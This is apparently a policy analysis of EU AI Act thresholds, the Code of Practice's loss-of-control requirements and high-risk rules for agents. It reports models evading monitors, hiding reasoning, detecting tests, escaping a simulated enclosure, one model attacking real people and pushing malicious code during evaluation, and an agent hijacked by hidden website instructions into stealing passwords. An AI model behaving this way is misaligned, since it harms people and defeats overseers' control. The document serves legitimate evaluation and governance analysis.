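A cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP would suggest that developers were limiting the size of their models to avoid the Act. The leading companies have little reason to do this, since staying below the threshold could mean giving up the frontier, and extra compute above it adds no further duties. Smaller developers near the threshold have more to gain. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are below it, but the US restrictions on advanced chips that their developers faced and the lower cost of running smaller models could also explain this. Compute estimates can be wrong by 30%, so even a real cluster would be hard to detect.

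Developers gain nothing under the Act by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because both count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The shift in spending towards reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that the threshold changed their behaviour, and performance gains are enough to explain it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became more important. This was after the political agreement on the Act but more than a year before the duties applied.

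The Act favours two kinds of spending, on distillation from a larger parent model and on computation at the time of use. Both have also grown for ordinary business reasons, since distilled models are cheap to run and customers pay for the better answers that extra computation produces. Showing that the threshold added to these motives would require a developer's own planning records.

### The dispute over perplexity

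By late 2026 the leading developers were looking for a different measure to use in voluntary limits on their own progress, rather than in the AI Act. Pachocki proposed perplexity on 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, and lower values mean better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

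Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the whole field would agree on such limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

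The main argument for using perplexity instead of compute is that it captures efficiency gains. If a better method gets the same result from a tenth of the compute, the compute figure falls but the loss stays the same. Progress in 2026 made this more important. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

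This comparison is between loss and time, so it does not by itself show that models improved without a matching rise in compute. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because some of the models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further and argued that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Much of it now goes into experiments, which the EU's count excludes.

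Perplexity is hard to compare between companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to test their models on the same text, and none of the models could have seen it in training.

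*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains there. The table gives some of the figures behind this objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

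| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data, in which nearly all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training. The EU's threshold is the better measure on this point because it counts cumulative compute, which includes reinforcement learning.

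Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. A developer could adjust the end of the training schedule or add a second training objective, which would worsen the reported loss without weakening the finished model. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss. To make a finished model look weak, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes the objection in the same way. Goodhart's law describes this incentive, which would be strongest if loss were used to set a binding limit. Loss is less vulnerable as an internal research measure, because a developer that distorted it would mislead its own staff.

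The third objection is that limiting pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. Anthropic linked flawed environments to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan also reported misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models from the same generation. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

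These scores support the objection only weakly. They suggest that models with stronger pre-training behave better, but testing the objection requires comparing equally capable models that had different amounts of reinforcement learning. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which Kaplan acknowledged could have improved its result. There is also an opposing risk, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, but they would have to improve fast enough to keep up.

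Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures are closer than compute or loss to the dangers that worry safety researchers. They are also harder to standardise, and the benchmarks in a capability index would need to be replaced regularly, like the six in the JRC study.

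## Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice and what companies test

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds, but it does not specify the tests. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter.

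The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can sign the Code or show in another way that it meets the Act's duties. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to meet the same duties, but without the Code's instructions.

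### Two routes to a list of risks

A company that has signed the Code identifies its model's risks in two ways. The first starts from five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company lists specific risks under these headings. It draws on the Code's examples, which range from major accidents to concentration of power, and on what it knows about its own model, similar models and past incidents. It then keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The company makes these judgments itself, so its final list could be short or empty.

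The second route leaves no such choice. Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, which the Code defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks that the model makes possible;
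- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

A company that considers loss of control remote must therefore still write scenarios for it, run evaluations, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

Measure 4.1 also requires a company to set measurable "systemic risk tiers", levels that determine which safeguards a model needs, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, except for the four specified risks. It must define the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities and may also include the model's tendencies.

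This requirement suits CBRN and cyber risks, where much of the danger comes from a malicious person getting capable help. Loss of control, by contrast, depends heavily on what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Suppose a company's tier starts at agents that can finish 20-hour tasks. Model X can finish 4-hour tasks and takes unauthorised actions in 5% of its runs, while Model Y can finish 40-hour tasks and takes them in 0.1%. Only Y reaches the tier, even though over 10,000 runs each, X would take unauthorised actions in 500 and Y in 10.

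There is a good argument for ranking capability above tendencies. A model that cannot carry out a long plan is unlikely to escape human control whatever its tendencies, so its limited capability is a reason for confidence even if no one trusts the model. Capability also tends to be easier to measure. But the argument no longer applies once a model passes the capability tier. For the most advanced models, evidence about tendencies then matters most, and the Code lets companies decide whether to include it in their tiers.

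### Autonomy as an ability and as a setting

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (how a model tends to behave), and 13 affordances and other circumstances (what the model's surroundings allow). The table groups the entries most directly related to agency.

| Subject | Capability | Propensity | Circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent action | Operating autonomously; planning over long periods | Pursuing goals, resisting changes to them, seeking power | Level of human oversight |
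| Tools | Using tools, including operating a computer | Using capabilities in harmful ways | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems |
| Being overseen | Evading oversight; knowing when it is being evaluated | Misalignment with human intent | Lack of explainability or transparency |
| Other AI systems | Automating AI research; replicating itself | Colluding, or failing to coordinate | Interactions with other models and systems |

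The Code lists autonomy under both capabilities and circumstances. Under capabilities, it is something the model can do, as it is for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Under circumstances, the Code gives "degree of model autonomy" as an example of the level of human oversight, which is close to the design choice that Feng and colleagues describe. Giving a coding agent access to live servers changes its circumstances but not its capabilities. According to the Code's preamble, signatories should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. This approach improves on the single autonomy factor in Annex XIII of the Act.

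The lists are a limited guide to testing because their entries are only potential sources to consider when identifying risks, and the Code gives no scale for any of them. The European Commission's help page on how the Code covers agents mentions autonomous operation, long-range planning, tool access, human oversight and interactions with other systems, though only as examples, and it mentions none of the ten propensities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the propensities more prominence and stresses that providers have to look beyond a model's capabilities.

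Some propensities are also hard to turn into a test. "Lawlessness" means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that would bind a person in a similar position, so evaluators must first decide what those duties are. The Code puts "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, probably because the drafters did not want to imply that models have human motives. Evaluators can still count how often a model does something, such as acquiring permissions its task does not require, without settling whether the model wanted them.

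Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that rules built around a single model or system will probably miss risks that arise from how people deploy agents. The list of circumstances partly addresses this. However, the signatory is usually the model's developer, which may know little about the permissions that thousands of other companies give to agents built on the model.

### What developers measure for loss of control

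No test measures loss of control as a whole. The Code lists possible origins of it, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of AI models, and developers measure some of these separately.

The length of task that an agent can finish is the most familiar measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the agent on the same set. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

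P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of 8 hours and b = 0.6 should succeed on 86% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. If a regulator wanted 80% reliability instead of 50%, the same agent's horizon would be about 1.6 hours. A legal tier defined in hours therefore means little unless it also states the success rate.

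Task length reflects an agent's ability to plan, persist and recover from mistakes. Anthropic used it in its safety policy before the Code existed, with a checkpoint at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Task length doesn't measure how much freedom the agent has in practice or whether it respects limits while doing the task. Unless the evaluator checks for broken rules, an agent that breaks one to complete a long task scores as well as an agent that completes it properly.

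The second common measure is how much AI research a model can automate. Models that do this research could improve their successors faster than people can check the results. The leading companies had thresholds for this before July 2025, but they defined them differently. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's was a model that would help its researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind had one for a model that could replace any of its teams of AI researchers at a similar cost.

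These thresholds concern a job, an increase in productivity and the cost of a team, so a model could cross one without crossing the others. They measure the potential for rapid change but not who directs it. A laboratory could automate most of its research and still keep firm control of its systems, and a model too weak to do research could ignore an instruction to stop. Companies also revise the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for research automation among the changes to the company's safety policy.

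Tests of unsanctioned behaviour come closer to measuring a model's tendencies. The evaluator places the model in a simulated workplace and records whether it exceeds its permissions, misleads its overseers or interferes with their work. Results depend on the scenario and instructions. For instance, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) instructed models to try to leave a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off declined in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the setting with the weakest protections, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

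Together, these figures imply success in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% measures ability, and the 64% a tendency to refuse. Neither measures how often the model would try to leave without being told to, which is the tendency that matters for loss of control.

Developers and evaluators also measure how much a model can do without leaving evidence. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about 6 minutes. This matters because overseers rely on a model's written reasoning to learn what it is planning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch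 it doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

All of these measures describe the model, but the Code defines loss of control by what people can no longer do. A more direct test would have staff try to redirect, retrain and shut down a working agent, and record how often each attempt succeeded. The result would depend on the agent and on whether anyone noticed the problem in time and had the authority to act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, analyse loss of control as a matter of degree. On that view, an agent that nobody can stop is a more severe case than one that ignores a single correction, and a company would need to specify which of these a tier is meant to prevent.

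### Rules for running the tests

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by adjusting its tools and computing power or training it further, and must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They should also test the model in the kind of software that customers will use with it.

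Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the setting matters. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices, where it lost money in the first trial but did much better months later with improved models and oversight tools. The same system was then used at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A test in Anthropic's offices would have poorly predicted how the system performed at the *Journal*.

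The Code also requires evaluation teams to have suitable expertise, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Teams should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company looks for qualified ones and finds none, or the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

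Outside reviewers had not always been given that much access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff assessed one part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. They relied only on the report itself and described the exercise as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After an Anthropic announcement about independent evaluators, they expected different terms in future. They reviewed the company's argument and did not test the model, so their work does not show whether Anthropic met Appendix 3.

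The phrase in the Code most likely to affect research is "at least state-of-the-art", which applies to evaluations, risk modelling and techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. If researchers develop a clearly better test for loss of control, signatories may have to adopt it even if the Code doesn't change. This gives researchers some influence over what the law requires, and gives companies a reason to follow their work. But nobody maintains an official list of the best methods, so a company and the AI Office could disagree about whether a new test is state of the art.

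### Company frameworks before and after the Code

If the Code had introduced the four risks, the companies' safety frameworks should differ before and after July 2025. The table compares the frameworks of three signatories with that of Meta, which did not sign.

| Company | Main categories before July 2025 | Main categories and additions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (signed) | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations under observation, with no threshold | 2026: biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings. The Mythos 5.2 model report also covers cyber and influence campaigns |
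| OpenAI (signed) | December 2023: CBRN, cyber, persuasion, model autonomy. April 2025: biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | August 2025: the GPT-5 report keeps the three April categories. 2026: reporting on GPT-6 Astra covers how well its reasoning can be monitored |
| Google DeepMind (signed) | February 2025: CBRN, cyber, AI research, deceptive alignment | September 2025: adds harmful manipulation and expands its treatment of misaligned models. 2026: reporting on Gemini 4 Argon covers monitorability |
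| Meta (did not sign) | February 2025: cyber; chemical and biological | April 2026: adds loss of control |

The frameworks support the reverse explanation, that the Code adopted categories already in use. OpenAI's first framework, published 19 months before the Code, tracked four risks that match the Code's almost one for one. It listed "persuasion" where the Code lists harmful manipulation, and "model autonomy" where the Code lists loss of control. Tests for misaligned behaviour also predate the Code. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 for scheming in 2024, and Anthropic included a long alignment assessment in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.

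The Code's drafters acknowledge part of this debt in Appendix 1.4, which states that the four risks take "international approaches" into account and refers to a recital of the Act that lists several of these risks. Public evaluators were doing similar work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, which has no law to enforce, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. The AI Office also took part in joint tests with other countries' institutes and was one of three members to run the cybersecurity agent evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Commission announced this a week after the Code came out, so the testing must have begun before publication.

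The Code then influenced company documents in turn. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer, draws first on the Code's third draft and second on a survey of what companies' policies had in common. By November 2025, METR (2025) had revised the sample around the Code's four risks. A company that adapts this template will organise its policy by the Code's categories, even though some of those categories came from company policies.

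The Code is more likely to have changed how companies treat harmful manipulation than how they treat loss of control. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, three months before the Code made manipulation a compulsory subject for signatories. Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the Code. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted this, but Google DeepMind attributed the addition to its own research on manipulation. OpenAI now has to assess manipulation to comply with the Code, whether or not its own framework tracks it. A company can record this assessment in a separate document for the AI Office, in which case the public would see no change.

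Meta's later framework is harder to interpret. Meta added loss of control without signing the Code, so signing was not necessary for the change. But Meta is a poor comparison case because the Act's duties apply to it anyway. California's law on frontier models had also come into force by then, and Stix and colleagues list it with the Code among recent rules that address loss of control. The Act, the Californian law, advances in Meta's own models and imitation of its competitors are all possible reasons for the change.

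### Nine million euros for the Code's categories

Public funding provides stronger evidence than the frameworks do that legal categories steered research. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that by early May 2025 the European Commission had opened a tender for technical help in assessing systemic risks under the AI Act. The tender was worth €9,080,000, and The EU AI Act Newsletter lists its six lots: the four specified risks, "sociotechnical" risks, and a software interface for evaluating agents. The loss of control lot was worth €1.8 million and the agent interface lot €1.08 million, together a little under a third of the total.

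The contracts in the European Commission's tender notice, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, borrow the Code's headings. The notice also requires contractors on the five risk lots to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a model of the risk, scenarios and corresponding thresholds, all of which then inform the evaluations. A research group that wins the contract for loss of control will therefore help define the term numerically. The notice justifies the work by the AI Office's enforcement tasks under the Act, which is direct evidence of the law's influence.

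The Commission opened the tender about two months before it published the final Code, when a third draft was available, so the contracts and the Code developed together. The spending resulted from the Act, which gives the AI Office powers to monitor and evaluate models, rather than from the published Code.

The first lot went to a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models for CBRN risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), one of the members, calls this its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's money therefore expanded and directed work that SecureBio was already doing for a government.

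The Commission will keep some of the evaluation tools private. This should make them harder to game, since developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But it also means outside researchers cannot check whether a private test of loss of control comes close to measuring it.

The EU has also paid for research on the Code's methods and wording. One of the six studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 examines what safety benchmarks can contribute to judging systemic risk, a question that signatories face whenever they use a benchmark as evidence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how companies should interpret the Code's commitment on internal responsibility for risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist, which helps a company organise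 its safety work but does not measure anything about a model.

### When the model recognises the test

A required test can fail to measure a tendency if the model realises it is being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes these results as part of a wider decline in how well overseers can follow what agents are doing.

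A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and reject it, or accept it and behave no differently, so the 96% figure doesn't measure the effect on behaviour. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

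cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect, and a simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, and awareness shapes its choices in 43% of them. If awareness always makes it behave well, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 57% of runs, where the rate is 1 / 0.57, or about 1.8%. But if awareness makes the model careless, because it thinks that nobody real can get hurt, the error goes the other way. With a rate of 2% in the aware runs, the rate in the others would be (1 − 0.43 × 2) / 0.57, or about 0.25%. The same test result is compatible with a sevenfold difference in the tendency it is supposed to measure.

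During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

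The Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk, and Appendix 3 requires evaluators to minimise deception during tests. But the methods it suggests, such as better prompts, more computing power and further training, work best for testing capabilities. If a model hides its skill at programming, an evaluator can use these methods to draw the skill out, and a single success proves that the model has it. Using them to make a model misbehave shows that it can be made to do so, but not whether it would by default. To find that out, the evaluator has to observe the model without pushing it to misbehave, in a setting it does not recognise as a test. Such settings become harder to build as models get better at recognising tests.

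Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models detected that they were being tested. A signatory could report the same results to the AI Office in either case, but only improved training would mean that the risk of losing control had fallen.

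## The EU's high-risk requirements applied to AI agents

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice is meant only for the few companies that provide models with systemic risk. A company that builds an agent on one of those models has separate duties under the AI Act if the agent is "high-risk". These duties concern how well the agent performs, who supervises it and what records it keeps. They are better suited to a system that makes one kind of decision than to one that takes a long series of actions.

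### Intended purpose and the all-purpose agent

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It may also be intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Classification under Annex III therefore depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

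A software company might sell employers an agent that helps them recruit. For each vacancy, the agent would search networking sites and the employer's database for candidates, message them about their experience, and rank those who reply. It would be high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about a similar agent.

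Classification is harder if the company sells the same software as a general office assistant, which might screen applicants one day and book flights the next. Companies did not know whether they could avoid the high-risk class by describing such an agent's purpose differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would settle most of that question. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The exclusion would have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the company's materials. A clause in the terms of service that forbids using the agent for recruitment would not be enough if the company's website shows it drawing up a shortlist of applicants.

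This is stricter than accepting a disclaimer, but the classification still depends on the company's documents, so two identical agents can fall into different classes if one company words its marketing material more carefully. The draft is not binding, and the Commission could still change it.

An employer might use a general assistant to rank job applicants even though the assistant's developer has properly excluded recruitment from its intended uses. Under Article 25, the employer can then become the system's legal provider because it has changed the intended purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the user of such a tool defines its intended purpose. That fits this employer, but Article 3(12) refers to the provider's intention, and under the draft guidelines a developer that markets a tool carelessly can be responsible before anyone has used it.

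The original developer must normally help the new provider comply. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, since the 2026 amendments, this means supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But the developer owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion therefore frees the developer from both sets of duties and leaves the testing to an employer who may know little about how the agent works.

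### Why a recruiter's approval makes no difference

The European Commission considers only an agent's intended use, not its independence, when deciding whether Annex III covers it. An agent that suggests a ranking of applicants is therefore in the same class as one that rejects applicants by itself. Adding an approval button does not change this classification, though it can change the result under the corporate safety thresholds that Feng and colleagues criticise.

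Article 6(3) exempts systems that have a listed use but little influence on the decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate their characteristics. The table applies the Commission's examples to functions that an agent might combine.

| Function on its own | Status in the draft | Reason |
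|---|---|---|
| Searching websites for candidates and listing matches | High-risk | It affects who gets considered |
| Ranking applicants | High-risk | It evaluates them |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt | It is purely logistical |
| Acknowledging applications by email | Exempt | It has no effect on selection |
| Ranking vacancies for a jobseeker | Outside the recruitment category | The jobseeker controls it and alone sees the results |

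If several components together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission treats them as one system, and names agentic systems as an example. A company therefore cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing its agent into modules that look harmless. Paragraph 90 of the draft could deny the exemption from this classification to any part of an agentic system, even a part that only books interviews for people a recruiter has already chosen. The Commission probably does not intend this, since paragraph 76 preserves the exemption for functions that are genuinely separable.

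The last row of the table shows that the classification depends little on agency. A jobseeker's agent could search, compare and rank as skilfully as the employer's, but it is not high-risk, because it does not control anyone else's access to work.

### The new dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the recruitment agent, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

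Under the grace period, a provider can keep selling a type of system that was already on the market by the relevant date without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This rule fits agents poorly because developers often replace the underlying model. If a replacement counts as a significant change, the provider has a reason to keep an older model even if a newer one would follow instructions better.

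### Accuracy that misses misconduct

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. This is straightforward for a classifier. If a program sorts 2,000 applications into "suitable" and "unsuitable" and agrees with experienced recruiters on 1,880 of them, its accuracy is 94%.

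Suppose that the recruitment agent's judgments also agree with recruiters 94% of the time. (All the figures for this agent are invented.) The employer has told it to search only approved sites, ask only about work, and leave rejections to a person. In 1,000 test runs, each covering one vacancy and 50 candidates, it breaks an instruction in 20:

- in 9 runs it reads candidates' private social media profiles;
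- in 7 it asks about health or family plans;
- in 4 it sends rejections itself.

The provider can truthfully declare an accuracy of 94%. Even if it counted every judgment in those 20 runs as wrong, the figure would fall only to about 92%. The violations might even improve accuracy, because private information can help predict whom a recruiter would choose.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy suits agents poorly because it assumes a correct answer exists. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is clearly right. In the recruitment example, there are correct answers only because recruiters supplied them, and a high score means that the agent shares the recruiters' judgment, including any prejudices.

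Consistency has similar problems. The Act does not define it, and evaluators usually measure it by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. If the agent's accuracy stays at 94% for six months, it counts as consistent in accuracy even if the share of runs with violations rises from 2% to 5%.

### Whether robustness can cover the rest

Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable of the Act's performance measures because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. To test a classifier's robustness, an evaluator might reformat CVs or add spelling mistakes and count how many labels change. To test an agent's, the evaluator would change its surroundings, for example by making a website stop responding or hiding an instruction in a CV to rank its author first, and record whether the agent still did its job within its limits. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a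 case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal passwords and code.

They object that the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, usually remedied by backup systems and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning after release, it focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. They argue that this leaves out most cases in which an agent's goals change or the agent pursues them in unintended ways.

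The text can be read more broadly. Article 15(4) covers errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and presents backups only as something that "may" achieve robustness. Recital 75 refers to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behavior", which reasonably describes reading private profiles. Gardhouse and colleagues concede that the duty might extend to failures among several interacting agents. This broader reading makes the 20 violations relevant, but it does not establish whether 20 in 1,000 is too many.

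### Risk management as the better answer

Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep reducing them throughout the system's life. For a classifier, this work centres on errors, such as wrongly rejecting women more often than men. The provider of an agent also has to examine what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's basic task to be making a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

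Article 9(8) also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The recruitment company could use the share of runs in which the agent exceeds its instructions as a metric, and set a limit of 0.5%. An agent that exceeded its instructions in 2% of runs would fail the test, however accurate it was.

Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 9 a partial corrective because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it may miss harms that nobody foresaw. In the recruitment example, however, design can prevent most of the violations. Restricting the agent's browser to approved sites would stop the 9 improper searches, and withholding permission to send rejections would stop another 4 violations. The 7 improper questions are harder to prevent because the agent writes its own messages,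 though a filter should catch some.

The objection is stronger when agents affect one another. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins. A provider that tested one of these algorithms alone would probably not have noticed the collusion. Recruitment could develop similar problems if applicants start using their own agents to answer the employer's.

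Reading Article 9 broadly also gives providers a lot of discretion. Another company could choose a limit of 5% for the same kind of agent, or a metric that ignores improper questions. Most providers assess their own compliance, so the agent could go on sale without anyone outside the company examining that choice. The Act therefore allows a sensible measure of an agent's conduct but does not ensure that providers use one.

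### Oversight after the messages have gone out

Under Article 14, people must be able to monitor a high-risk system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. An evaluator can test this for a classifier by giving reviewers some wrong labels and counting how many they correct. If the classifier screens applicants, the organization using it can wait for the reviewer's decision before acting on an application.

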